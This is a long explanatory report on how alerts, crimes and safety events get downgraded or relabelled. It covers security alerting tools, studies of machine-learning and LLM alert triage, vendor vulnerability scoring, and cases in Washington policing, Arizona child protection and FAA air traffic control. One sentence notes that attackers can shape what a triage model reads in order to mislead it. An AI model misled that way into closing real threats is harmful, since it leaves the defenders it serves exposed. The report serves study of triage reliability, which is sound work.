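SaaS Alerts makes software that monitors cloud accounts, such as Microsoft 365, for firms that run IT for other businesses. The company's *Customize Alert Severity* explains that changing a type of alert to low stops the email and the ticket, but the event still appears in a log. Only an administrator can make the change. It applies only to future events, so an auditor may see the same kind of event labeled critical in March and low in April.

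A vendor can also lower severity labels for many customers at once. SaaS Alerts' *Quiet mode default severity for alerts* lists new defaults, which the company introduced because its library had grown to more than 280 alert types and produced too much noise. The new defaults reduce the number of critical types from 31 to 4 and increase the number of low types from 174 to 256. According to the full list of changes, 84 of the 112 types that used to produce a ticket or email no longer do.

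| Event | Old default | Quiet mode |
|---|---|---|
| Login from outside an approved location | Critical | Medium |
| Confirmed phishing | Critical | Medium |
| Multi-factor authentication switched on | Critical | Low |
| Microsoft auditing switched off | Critical | Low |
| An alert suppressed | Medium | Low |
| Logins from several internet addresses | Low | Critical |

Some of these changes are sensible. Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, so turning it on makes an account safer and hardly warrants a critical alert. The payroll login would fall to medium severity, which still produces a ticket.

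The low label for disabled auditing is much harder to defend. Audit records show what users have done, and without them the software may miss later events that it would have labelled critical. Quiet mode also means that nobody gets a message when a colleague suppresses an alert. SaaS Alerts says customers can use its other tools to tighten controls and act on threats, which may be enough for those who have set them up, but quiet mode lowers the alert for switching off one of those tools, Respond, from critical to low.

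Settings can also combine in ways that nobody intended. Datadog, another monitoring company, lets customers write rules that change the severity of findings, for example on isolated systems. Datadog's *Severity Modifier Rules* explains that these rules run before the ones that mute findings, set due dates and create tickets, and that the later rules use the changed severity. Suppose one engineer lowers every finding on isolated servers by one level, and another mutes all low findings. Each rule is reasonable, but together they mute every medium finding on those servers. If the first rule identifies isolated servers by a tag, and someone later connects a server to the internet without removing the tag, its medium findings stay muted.

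Datadog puts a marker beside a changed severity label to show which rule changed it, and for many software flaws it also shows the original severity and score. But if someone later edits or deletes the rule, findings that have already closed keep the changed label. A count of last year's closed critical findings could therefore be too low because of a rule that no longer exists.

### What a suppression rule switches off

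GuardDuty is Amazon's threat detection service for its cloud customers. AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty* describes rules that send matching findings straight to an archive, and suggests them for false positives, low-value findings and "threats you do not intend to act on". An auditor therefore needs to know whether an archived finding was a harmless event or a real threat that the customer had decided to accept.

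Suppression also affects other defences. GuardDuty doesn't send suppressed findings to the customer's ticketing tools or long-term storage, start malware scans in response to them, or use them to detect multi-stage attacks. AWS warns that a customer who suppresses every finding about the container clusters that run its applications could miss an attack that begins there and ends with access to sensitive data. Each finding might mean little alone, so a reviewer who judged them one at a time could approve every suppression and still miss the attack.

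GuardDuty keeps archived findings, including suppressed ones, for 90 days. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, so a suppressed finding may be gone by the time a company investigates.

AWS recommends writing narrow suppression rules, and only for findings that a customer has repeatedly identified as false positives. For example, a company that scans its own network for weaknesses can suppress port-scan findings from the machines that do the scanning. This downgrade is justified because the company knows what is causing the alerts. In an organisation with several accounts, only the GuardDuty administrator can create these rules.

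Default settings can make it easy to close too many incidents. When a user creates an automation rule from an incident in Microsoft Sentinel, another security product, the form already includes an action that closes matching incidents as benign, according to a Microsoft guide. The user can delete that action, but someone in a hurry may leave it in. Microsoft also says a lowered severity can trigger a rule, so a team could help catch bad downgrades by having Sentinel notify a second person each time.

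### How past mistakes become training labels

Many security operations centres now want software to triage alerts. One approach is to train a program to copy how analysts handled past alerts. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which dismisses clearly benign alerts and moves critical ones up the queue.

Engineers train such a program on thousands of old alerts. Each alert is recorded with details such as its type, the time and the machine involved, along with the analyst's decision to escalate or close it. The program learns which details predict which decision. If an analyst mistakenly closed an alert about a real attack, that alert is labeled harmless in the training data, and the program learns to close others like it.

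Suppose a centre receives 1,000 alerts a month, of which 100 are real attacks. Eighty of the attacks are loud, such as thousands of failed logins, and analysts escalate them all. The other 20 look like routine file copying. Analysts escalate 8 of these quiet attacks and wrongly close 12. A program that copies the most common past decision for each kind of alert will then close all 20. If the centre retrains it each month on the previous month's decisions, this happens:

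| Month | Who decides | Real attacks escalated | Real attacks closed | Share of labelled attacks caught in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysts | 88 | 12 | No test |
| 2 | Program trained on month 1 | 80 | 20 | 91% (80 of 88) |
| 3 | Program trained on month 2 | 80 | 20 | 100% (80 of 80) |

The program's test score rises from 91% to 100%, but it still misses one attack in five. The score rises because the training data no longer includes the eight quiet attacks that analysts had caught, so none of the remaining examples contradict the program's output.

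Real centres have some protection because they may keep older data, or learn of a missed attack from the damage it did and correct the label. They can also reread a random sample of closed alerts. In the example, the program closes 920 alerts a month, so a 5% sample contains 46 alerts and, on average, one missed attack. But these analysts recognise only 40% of quiet attacks, so they would find a missed attack in only about a third of months. Planted cases avoid this problem because the tester already knows the right label.

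Analysts who have seen too many false alarms probably make more of these mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues warn that labels from tired analysts may contain the biases that a training method is supposed to correct.

### How many attacks AI triage misses

Newer systems use large language models, which can search logs and write down the reasons for their decisions. To judge one, a company needs to know both how many alerts it still sends to people and how many alerts about real attacks it closes, because a system that closed every alert would save the most work but miss every attack.

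Tsegai and colleagues measured both in ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded activity on a company network during a staged attack. They used 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, investigated each one by searching the logs, then escalated or dismissed it. The team tried five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single quick pass to repeated self-checking.

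All five methods did badly. The best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%, while they sent analysts between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts. Attacks made up 18% of the alerts, so a method that sent analysts only 8.5% was bound to miss more than half of them. Ndichu and colleagues put the usual tolerance for missed threats in working systems at under 2%. About 92% of the alerts the best method closed were harmless, so it would still have looked respectable on that measure.

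The transcripts suggest why the model closed so many attacks. One method dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may only mean the model searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. With four of the five methods, the model also found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, although a dismissed alert may get no further review. Self-checking often made decisions worse. When the model wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 decisions and spoiled 132, mostly by dismissing alerts it had been about to escalate or escalating harmless ones.

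Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that requires stronger evidence to close an alert. One AI agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. To close an alert, the third agent needs either positive evidence of a harmless cause or a thorough enough search. AIDA missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The third agent overruled 31 proposals to escalate and was right every time, so the stricter standard still allowed justified downgrades.

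The 3.1% figure is less reassuring for serious attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an attacker scanning websites for weaknesses, which is noisy and happens early in an attack. The other five came from scanning for network services and gaining higher privileges on a machine, and AIDA missed four of them. The team says five alerts are too few to support a conclusion, but an intruder with administrator rights is far more dangerous than one still looking for a way in. In a second recorded attack, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA missed one of 20 attack alerts.

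AIDA's results also depended heavily on the model. In a smaller test, it caught 50 of 54 attack alerts when it ran on Qwen3.5 9B but only 5 on Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. A company that switches to a cheaper model could therefore downgrade thousands of alerts without changing any rules. Models available in late 2026 are far stronger than GPT-4.1 and may miss fewer attacks, but a company would have to test that on its own alerts.

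Other studies provide less information about missed attacks. Wei and colleagues, some of whom work at the security company Fluency Security, divided triage among several AI agents in their system CORTEX. They report a false-positive rate of 14.2% for CORTEX, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. However, they calculate this rate from alerts that the system judged not to need action. Errors among those alerts would normally be missed threats, not false alarms, so it is unclear which kind of error the rate measures.

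CORTEX's F1 score for alerts that needed action rose from 0.66 to 0.78. F1 combines precision P, the share of escalated alerts that deserved it, with recall R, the share of real threats caught:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 of 0.78 means a recall of 0.64 if precision is perfect. A system with that score could therefore miss no threats or as many as 36% of them. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but don't report it in their results tables.

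A single accuracy figure can hide missed critical alerts. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained models that choose the severity label themselves, from low to critical, and report 94.2% accuracy. If critical alerts are rare, a model could reach that figure and still miss most of them, like the analyst in the detector example who closed every alarm unread.

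### When the right label changes

An AI system can also become out of date. If a company blocks an attacker's address at its firewall, alerts about that address may no longer need escalation, so analysts are right to start closing them. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system designed to keep up with such changes and tested on alerts from a large company's security centre.

For each of four alert types, an AI model writes triage instructions from 100 past alerts and revises them repeatedly. The system then accepts only instructions that would have escalated every alert that analysts escalated, and picks the most accurate of these. If no version qualifies, people handle all the alerts. Chen and colleagues tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each type. Their averages over three runs imply these results:

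| Alert type | Threats in the later sample | Threats missed | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 0 | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | About 12 | 76% |
| Possible password theft | 19 | 0 | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0 | 98% |

REFINE had a perfect record on past alerts but not on later ones. For suspicious programs, it missed about a fifth of the later threats, though two competing methods missed 42% and 51%. For password theft, it caught every threat but saved much less work than before, because most of the later harmless alerts came from programs absent from the training sample. It escalated many of these unfamiliar alerts, which wastes analysts' time but is safer than closing them.

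One training run shows how a reasonable exception can hide threats. The model added a rule to dismiss alerts about programs that met four conditions for being trusted. Accuracy on the past alerts rose from 56% to 86%, but the new instructions would have dismissed two of the eight real threats. Choosing by accuracy alone would have favoured a later version that reached 94% but still dismissed one real threat. The system rejected it for one that was 91% accurate and missed none.

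REFINE can still repeat analysts' mistakes. Its labels are the analysts' everyday decisions, which Chen and colleagues say reflect the company's standards and risk tolerance. If an analyst had closed an alert about a real attack, REFINE would be counted as correct for closing it too. The design includes spot checks of the alerts the system closes, and a single missed threat triggers retraining on recent decisions. If those decisions include the system's own closures, retraining could bring back the feedback loop.

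Evidence from real workplaces is scarce. Of the 87 core studies in the survey by Ndichu and colleagues, only nine used real operational alerts or a working deployment, and four of those nine share authors with the survey. Only one of the 87 was tested in more than one environment. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating published results as upper bounds on what a working centre would get. In one field study they describe, 45 analysts sent GPT-4 3,090 queries over ten months, mainly to understand commands and to write or edit text, and kept the important decisions for themselves. Attackers can also influence what a triage model reads, so a system that performs well on ordinary alerts may do worse against someone trying to mislead it.

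### Vendors that score their own flaws

Companies also use severity scores to decide how soon to fix flaws in their software. Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. A score of 9.0 or more is critical, and 4.0 to 6.9 is medium. The software's maker often supplies the score, even though a high score may embarrass the maker and oblige its customers to make urgent repairs.

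A flaw's CVSS score depends on several judgements. Suppose a flaw lets someone take full control of a server over the internet. An independent analyst decides that the attack is simple and needs no account, which gives a score of 9.8 under CVSS version 3.1. The vendor decides that the attack depends on unusual conditions and that the attacker must already be an administrator, which gives 6.6. If a customer fixes critical flaws in three days and medium ones in 60, the vendor's two judgements delay the repair by 57 days.

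The vendor may be right, since it knows its product best and may know that the standard settings block the simple attack. A single disagreement is therefore weak evidence of bias. A vendor that repeatedly scored its own flaws lower than outsiders did would be more suspicious, especially if the gap always came from the same judgement. To check this, an auditor needs the vendor's score and an outsider's score for each flaw, along with the choices behind both.

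Until April 2026, NIST scored every flaw submitted to the US National Vulnerability Database, even if the submitter had already provided a score. It no longer routinely adds a second score, even for flaws that meet its new priority criteria, because it wants to avoid duplicated effort and concentrate its staff elsewhere. NIST has also stopped rechecking every entry that changes after its staff have analysed it. It now rechecks an entry only if it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis.

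Anyone can still email NIST to request a separate score, but when the policy began, it was unclear how quickly staff would answer, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). Volume is a constraint. NIST analysed a record of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, while *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-assisted research. Better automation might eventually make routine second scores practical again.

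Scores given on request are a poor substitute for an audit. People will mostly ask about scores they already doubt, so a comparison based on those requests would probably exaggerate how often vendors and NIST disagree. It would also leave out any vendor whose low scores nobody had questioned.

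## Relabelling reported cases in policing, child protection and air traffic control

A police commander whose chief keeps asking why burglaries have risen has a reason to understate them, much as a software company that scores its own flaws has a reason to score them low. The commander can lower the number by preventing burglaries or by recording some of them as something else. In Washington, investigators have accused senior police officers of relabelling crimes in this way. Child protection staff in Arizona marked reports as "not investigated" when they had more reports than they could handle, and managers at a radar facility in Texas recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors.

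### From a patrol report to the published count

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department divides the city into seven districts, each under a commander. An officer who responds to a crime writes a report describing what happened and naming an offence. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department’s Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026), a sergeant or lieutenant then checks that the report is complete and names the right offence, and can send it back for correction. Watch commanders or specialist detectives also review some offences, such as homicides and sexual assaults. Once a supervisor approves the report, its data goes into a public crime map and a daily table of citywide counts, often called the daily crime report.

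The public counts cover only nine categories of offence. The department counts each incident once, under its most serious offence, so an incident drops out of the counts if its label falls outside those categories. The police still have the report and can still investigate.

The department also sends data to the FBI, which uses its own definitions. An attack with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the city's law but an aggravated assault in the FBI's figures. The FBI also receives up to ten offences per incident, and its count rises with the number of victims. A label that keeps a crime out of the city's public counts may therefore not affect the national counts.

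Three pairs of labels come up repeatedly in the Washington investigations.

| What happened | Label in the daily crime report | Milder label outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone fires a gun and hits nobody | Assault with a dangerous weapon | Endangerment with a firearm |
| Someone enters a home and takes a television | Burglary | Unlawful entry |
| Someone walks off with another person's property | Theft | Taking property without right |

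In each row, the right label depends largely on what the offender intended. Burglary requires an intention to commit a crime inside, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner of the property, and assault requires an attack or threat against someone. Officers often can't tell what an offender intended, especially if the offender has left, so in many cases a supervisor can argue for the milder label, whether honestly or dishonestly.

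*Leadership Breakdown* (House Oversight Committee Majority Staff, 2025) includes a district commander's example of each of the first two changes. It refers to the commanders by letter to protect them from retaliation. Commander A had reported a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. The patrol chief phoned an executive assistant chief, then called back and said it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. Commander A asked whether this was a question or an order, and was told that the executive assistant chief had decided it was endangerment. Commander A mentioned no new evidence that would explain the change.

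Commander B described reports in which a resident came home to find the door open and the television gone, and the police recorded an unlawful entry and a theft. The missing television is fairly good evidence that the intruder entered to steal, so burglary was probably the right label. The daily report also includes thefts, so the incident may still have been counted as one, but the district's burglary figure would have been one lower. If an officer recorded only the unlawful entry, the incident would not have appeared in the public counts.

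These changes can happen before anyone enters a label in the records system. Commanders told the majority staff that Pamela Smith, who led the department for about two years until the end of 2025, required them to brief their superiors on crimes in the published categories before classifying those crimes. Gregg Pemberton, who chairs the police union, told a local television station that when a victim reports a felony, a lieutenant or captain will come to the scene and tell officers to write up a lesser offence (quoted in FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data*, 2025).

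If that happens, the system contains only the milder label, so a search for changed labels won't find the undertriage. A reviewer would have to compare the label with the officer's description of events, and even that might not help if the supervisor also influenced the description.

### Pressure at the crime briefings

In the early 1990s the New York police began using a system called CompStat, in which commanders answer to their superiors for the crime figures in their areas. Washington's police adopted parts of it from 2002. Commanders there attended one crime briefing a week under earlier chiefs. Under Chief Smith they had five a week, two in person and three by video, according to House Oversight Committee Majority Staff.

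Commander E recalled being brought to the front of a briefing after about 13 robberies in one night and asked how this could have happened. "I did feel like I did the robberies after I left," the commander said. Commander A remembered the chief threatening to replace Commander E with someone who could control crime in the district. Commander E also said that the chief would be more upset by a rise in the nine published categories of offence than by a rise in others. Unlike anger about crime in general, this gives a commander a reason to classify an incident as endangerment rather than assault.

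The committee's Republican majority staff interviewed the seven district commanders and an eighth who was suspended. They concluded that Smith had pressured commanders into manipulating the figures, and wrote that commanders had been told many times to lower classifications. The only specific instruction they quoted was the one about Commander A's shooting.

The committee's Democrats replied five days later with different passages from the same interviews. In House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff's *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), Commander D says they have not experienced pressure to change classifications, and Commander F says no when asked about indirect pressure to use the newer, milder offences. Several commanders also describe ordinary reasons for changing a label, such as witnesses withdrawing their accounts or officers finding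 a video that shows the crime didn't happen as reported.

Commander D also disputed that endangerment with a firearm was a softer label in practice. They said that before the city council created the offence, police would probably have recorded most such cases as unlawful discharge, which carries a lower penalty. If so, the new offence meant that many shootings were recorded as a more serious crime, though it could still lead police to record others as a less serious one.

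Commander B told the committee that commanders who hid crimes would harm themselves, because the chief would move officers to districts with higher crime figures. This is a real incentive to report accurately, but a commander who expects to be publicly reprimanded within days, and perhaps transferred, may worry less about losing some officers next month.

The accounts conflict less than they appear to in the two reports. Commander D denied being pressured to relabel cases but agreed that commanders feared being transferred if their numbers rose. A chief can make people afraid of rising numbers without telling them to falsify the figures, and some will find their own way to lower them.

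Mayor Muriel Bowser objected that two officials supplied 20 of the majority report's 22 block quotations complaining about Smith's management, and that the committee had interviewed neither Smith nor any assistant chief (Newsday, 2025). The Democratic staff complained that the majority had not released the full transcripts. Both parties had a lot at stake because President Trump had taken temporary control of the department in August 2025 and accused it of publishing false figures to hide rising crime.

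### What investigators found in the reports

Interviews can suggest why people relabelled crimes, but someone has to read the reports to count the wrong labels. The office of Jeanine Pirro, the US Attorney for Washington and a Trump appointee, reviewed nearly 6,000 police reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. In December 2025 Pirro announced that a "significant number" of the reports were misclassified in a way that made crime look lower. Her office brought no charges, and Pirro said the conduct "does not rise to the level of a criminal charge", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*.

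A leaked draft of the office's findings gives smaller numbers for shootings and assaults. According to a summary by House Oversight Committee Democratic Staff, the office found six reports wrongly labelled as endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten labelled as aggravated assault that should have been assault with a dangerous weapon. If that summary is right, Commander A's example was either unusual or a case in which endangerment was a defensible label. Calculating an error rate from these figures would require knowing whether the office chose its 6,000 reports at random or because they looked suspicious.

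According to The Washington Times (2026), the US Attorney's Office referred the matter to the department, and the department's interim chief, Jeffery Carroll, announced in May 2026 that internal affairs had finished its investigation. The House Oversight Committee's *Comer Demands All Records from Completed Internal Investigation* (2026) had already disclosed in April that investigators had substantiated claims against members of the leadership. The department has not released the 554-page report, but journalists have seen it.

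The largest numbers concern theft. The Washington Times (2026), citing the document, reported that a captain downgraded 360 theft reports to "taking property without right". The captain admitted the labels were improper and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff" at crime briefings. The Second District, which includes the White House, used that label much more than other districts. Its commander is accused of having 390 thefts reclassified, according to the Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring*, which cites Washington City Paper.

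The commander whose suspension had prompted the internal investigation had reclassified 157 offences and told investigators that the changes were corrections. As with the payroll alert, a correction and a response to pressure can look the same in the records, so a reviewer would have to reread the 157 reports to see whether the facts supported the new labels. The reviewer could also check whether the commander ever changed a label to a more serious offence, since someone who is only fixing mistakes should find some in both directions.

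In the Seventh District, by contrast, investigators found frequent misclassification of more serious crimes, including burglary and assault with a dangerous weapon. A lieutenant told them that everyone knew the district was "cooking the books". That is one officer's opinion, but it fits the misclassification investigators say they found in the reports.

The investigators linked 19 officers to misconduct, and the department proposed to dismiss 13. NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting* describes how some are accused of pressing officers to choose lesser offences and others of editing reports themselves, on orders or on their own initiative. By late July 2026, eleven were still on leave, two had left the department, and the disciplinary cases were continuing, according to Newsday (2026).

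Smith has denied the accusations throughout. She told a television interviewer in December 2025 that she has "never and will never authorize" manipulation of crime numbers. She did not speak to the internal investigators, who concluded that her treatment of staff had a "drastic and negative effect" on the department but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime. That supports her denial about giving orders, but it doesn't settle whether the briefings led others to misclassify crimes, as the captain says they did.

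Smith's briefings can't explain everything, because similar complaints predate her time as chief. Charlotte Djossou, a former police sergeant, sued the department's leaders in 2020 and accused them of misclassifying offences to lower the statistics. According to the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, records in that case showed police leaders telling subordinates to underclassify some thefts to keep them out of the public figures. The parties settled in August 2025.

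### How far the totals were wrong

The fall in violence could be real even though hundreds of thefts were relabelled. A death is hard to record as something milder. Jeff Asher, a crime analyst who compiles data from police departments across the country, told FactCheck.org that Washington's murder figures were "very reliable". They closely matched those the FBI received, and their trend matched two independent sources, including the health department's record of firearm injuries. Bowser pointed to hospital data showing that firearm injuries fell by 33% in the first ten months of 2025. With two weeks of that year left, homicides were down 31%. Commander A, the department's harshest critic among the eight, also told the committee that crime was well below its 2023 level.

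The figures for other crimes are less certain. Asher thought the department's public data probably overstated the overall fall in crime, although its reports to the FBI didn't seem to have the same problem. The police union says the FBI's data for 2024 show violent crime rising by about 2%, while the department's figures show a fall of 28%. Different definitions could easily explain different totals, but they would less easily explain such different trends unless the mix of crimes also changed. Even so, Asher warned that underreporting usually has an innocent cause, and that the fall in robberies was too uniform across districts for one commander to have produced it.

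If the true number of crimes stays constant, for example at 1,000 burglaries a year in one district, police can use relabelling to show a fall every year only by relabelling more cases each year.

| Year | Burglaries relabelled | Burglaries published | Published change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000 | |
| 2 | 50 | 950 | −5.0% |
| 3 | 100 | 900 | −5.3% |
| 4 | 150 | 850 | −5.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 | +17.6% |

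Relabelling another 50 burglaries in year 3 would only keep the figure at 950, so the commander has to relabel 100 to show a further fall. The number relabelled can therefore drift upward from year to year. A new commander who stops relabelling in year 5 and records every burglary correctly will have to explain a rise of 17.6% at the next briefing, even though the actual number of burglaries hasn't changed.

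In Washington, killings were down 36% and robberies 26% from a year earlier by mid-May 2026, but assaults with a dangerous weapon were up 37%, according to The Washington Times. Officers who knew that investigators were reading their reports may have stopped choosing milder labels for assaults. Assaults may also have become more common, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

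The public crime figures also affect how police deploy officers. Several commanders told the committee that they use the daily crime report to see where crime is rising and decide where to send officers. If ten burglaries on the same few streets are recorded as unlawful entries, a commander who plans patrols from the burglary figures may send officers elsewhere. The effect on individual victims is less clear, because detectives can also investigate unlawful entries.

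### The review unit that closed in 2013

Washington once had a Staff Review Unit that checked whether the offence on each police report matched the description of events. Its reviewers were civilians and police officers on limited duty. They worked outside the patrol districts, so no district commander could transfer them over a week of bad crime figures. They could return a report to the officer who wrote it, and a coordinator in the unit made the final decision if officers, sergeants and reviewers disagreed.

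The department disbanded the unit without replacing it around 2013, when it changed its records system. The risk was already known by then. The New York police had set up a committee after whistleblowers complained, and in April 2013 it recommended stronger checks on crime reports. The few reviewers who remained in Washington mostly checked whether reports met the FBI's requirements, which may help explain why Asher found fewer problems in the FBI's data than in the public counts.

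District commanders and their supervisors became responsible for catching wrong labels, but those labels were also used to measure their performance. They were also short of time. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined 107 reports that supervisors had sent back between 2021 and 2025, and found that 66 had a blank or inadequate description or lacked other required information. Chasing these details leaves supervisors less time to check whether a theft should have been recorded as a burglary.

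Some errors were discovered only by chance. In August 2025 a police supervisor, apparently believing that three calls were about the same event, told a dispatcher to record them under one case number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to be about three separate burglaries close together. Had the dispatcher not done so, two burglaries would have been left out of the count, even though no offence had been relabelled.

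The department's written rules still gave duties to the review unit more than a decade after the unit closed, so anyone who read them would have believed that a check existed. The department's risk managers had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations began. The records system let authorised users change the offence on an approved report without telling the officer who wrote it, and no unit routinely read the logs of such changes.

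Bowser had asked the inspector general to examine the allegations after the congressional and federal findings appeared. The office reviewed the department's controls from 2015 to 2025 instead of repeating those investigations, and it did not test whether the published figures were accurate. Newsday noted that the inspector general's findings did not indicate fraud or intent, but an inspection of controls wouldn't normally establish either. Some interviewees did describe supervisors influencing labels to match the crime trends they expected or wanted. Staff also said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously.

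The department accepted all five of the inspector general's recommendations. It planned for a new Data Quality and Compliance Branch to start checking reports in August 2026 and be fully running by the new year. Its risk managers will audit the process annually. It declined to compare emergency calls with crime reports, saying that call operators use only broad categories and often have very little information.

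The new branch will be independent of the patrol districts, which removes the conflict of interest that followed the closure in 2013. Its reviewers should therefore be able to resist pressure for low numbers from a district commander. But the branch will sit within the chief's executive office, so if the pressure comes from the chief, as the House majority alleges it did under Smith, the reviewers will be working for the person applying it. In England and Wales, inspectors from outside each police force check how it records crime, which avoids this problem.

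### Arizona's uninvestigated reports

Arizona's Child Protective Services ran a statewide hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law required the agency to investigate every call that met the definition of a report. In November 2013 the state disclosed that staff had marked more than 6,000 such reports "NI", for "not investigated", since 2009. Most dated from the previous 20 months.

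A small team at the child protection agency had reviewed incoming reports and closed some before they reached a field investigator. The agency had far more cases than its investigators could handle, and closing the reports that looked least serious kept their queue shorter. An agency that can't visit every family should start with those where a child seems to be in most danger.

But the "not investigated" label ended the duty to visit the rest instead of postponing it. It also hid part of the shortage from the legislators deciding how many investigators to pay for, just as an understaffed security team hides part of its own shortage when it relabels alerts.

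The relabelled reports were not investigated, so no one from the agency spoke to the child, looked at the home or checked with a teacher. The head of the department that ran the agency said at the time that someone had later made another allegation of abuse in at least 125 of the cases, or about 2% of the reports. That is a minimum, because the figure would not include abuse that nobody reported a second time.

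Gregory McKay, a former Phoenix detective, found the reports. He ran the department's separate unit for allegations of criminal abuse, so he could see the agency's cases without depending on the managers who had closed them. Governor Jan Brewer ordered the state to investigate all the reports. The state dismissed several of the officials involved, and in 2014 it moved child protection out of the larger department into a new agency with more money for staff.

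### Controllers' errors recorded as pilots' errors

Controllers at the Dallas-Fort Worth radar facility guide aircraft approaching and leaving the area's airports, and must usually keep them at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) called it an operational error if a controller let two aircraft get closer than the rules allowed, and a pilot deviation if a pilot caused the problem, for example by climbing above the assigned height.

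Anne Whiteman, a controller at the facility, complained that managers were covering up operational errors. The US Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and reported in 2005 that managers had failed for years to investigate such errors properly. The FAA promised to fix the problem, but Whiteman complained again. In 2008 the inspector general found that between November 2005 and July 2007 managers had intentionally misclassified 62 events as pilot deviations or as no violation. Of these, 52 were actually operational errors and 10 were less serious controller mistakes.

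After an operational error, the FAA was supposed to find out what the controller had done and whether they needed more training. It could also look for a pattern, such as a badly designed route that kept bringing aircraft together. If managers called the event a pilot deviation instead, the FAA skipped these steps and pursued the pilot, who could face a penalty for the controller's error. If managers decided that nothing had gone wrong, nobody learned from the event.

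Suppose a facility has 60 controller errors in a year, and 20 of them happen where the same two routes cross. If managers relabel half of all the errors as pilot deviations, only about ten controller errors will be recorded at the crossing, and the facility's total of 30 will look unremarkable. An engineer who studies controller errors to decide which routes to redesign may never examine the crossing.

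Although the managers had no backlog to clear, the number of errors reflected on their own facility, and they had the power to decide what counted as an error. After the second investigation, the FAA moved the facility's senior managers out of their posts and strengthened outside checks. It also planned to equip such facilities with software that detects aircraft flying too close together, which the centres handling high-altitude traffic already had. This software makes it much harder for a manager to record that nothing happened, although it can't determine who was at fault.

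### Motive, authority and effect

| | Washington police | Arizona child protection | Dallas-Fort Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Fear of blame for published crime figures, by some officers' accounts; others say they were correcting labels | Too many reports for the staff | Keeping the facility's count of controller errors low |
| Authority to relabel | Supervisors could correct an offence if the facts supported it | None, because the law required an investigation | Managers could classify events, but had to follow the evidence |
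| Main effect | Lower published figures, which also guided patrols | No investigation of the child's situation | No proper review of the controller, and sometimes an inquiry into the pilot |

The Arizona label was the easiest to audit. No one had the authority to skip an investigation, so every report marked "not investigated" was a breach, and a database search could have counted them in 2009. In Washington, someone has to read the reports, because "taking property without right" is sometimes the correct label. At Dallas-Fort Worth, an auditor also needed the radar recordings, because the managers' written account might contain the same mistake as their label.

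The remedy also depends on the motive. An independent review unit would probably have caught many of Washington's 360 relabelled thefts, but in Arizona it would have sent thousands of reports back to investigators who had no time for them. Arizona needed more investigators, or a lawful way to postpone the less urgent cases while keeping them visible. More staff would have helped little at Dallas-Fort Worth, where managers had time to classify events correctly but chose not to.

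Harm to the public is clearest in Arizona, where a child might have stayed in danger because nobody came. Because of the labels used at Dallas-Fort Worth, the causes of some near misses went uncorrected, though none of the 62 events was a collision. In Washington the clearest damage is to the police figures. Commanders used them to place officers, so the damage was not harmless, but nobody has shown how many patrols went to the wrong streets.

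Routine audits exposed none of these practices. A controller complained twice, the head of a neighbouring unit looked at another team's cases, and a police sergeant went to court five years before the federal investigation. All three could see individual cases, while outsiders saw only totals.

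## Known hazards accepted as routine: the Space Shuttle and the Boeing 737 MAX

The managers in Texas deliberately recorded controllers' errors as pilots' errors. But engineers and managers can also in good faith classify a hazard as less serious than it is, in open meetings, with signatures and supporting analysis. NASA did this with two hazards on the Space Shuttle, and seven people died on Challenger in 1986 and seven on Columbia in 2003. Boeing underrated a flight-control failure on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

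A police report with the wrong label affects one case. These were standing classifications, which applied to every flight until someone changed them.

### A higher rating and a waived rule

Each Shuttle launched with two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected the gas to touch the O-rings.

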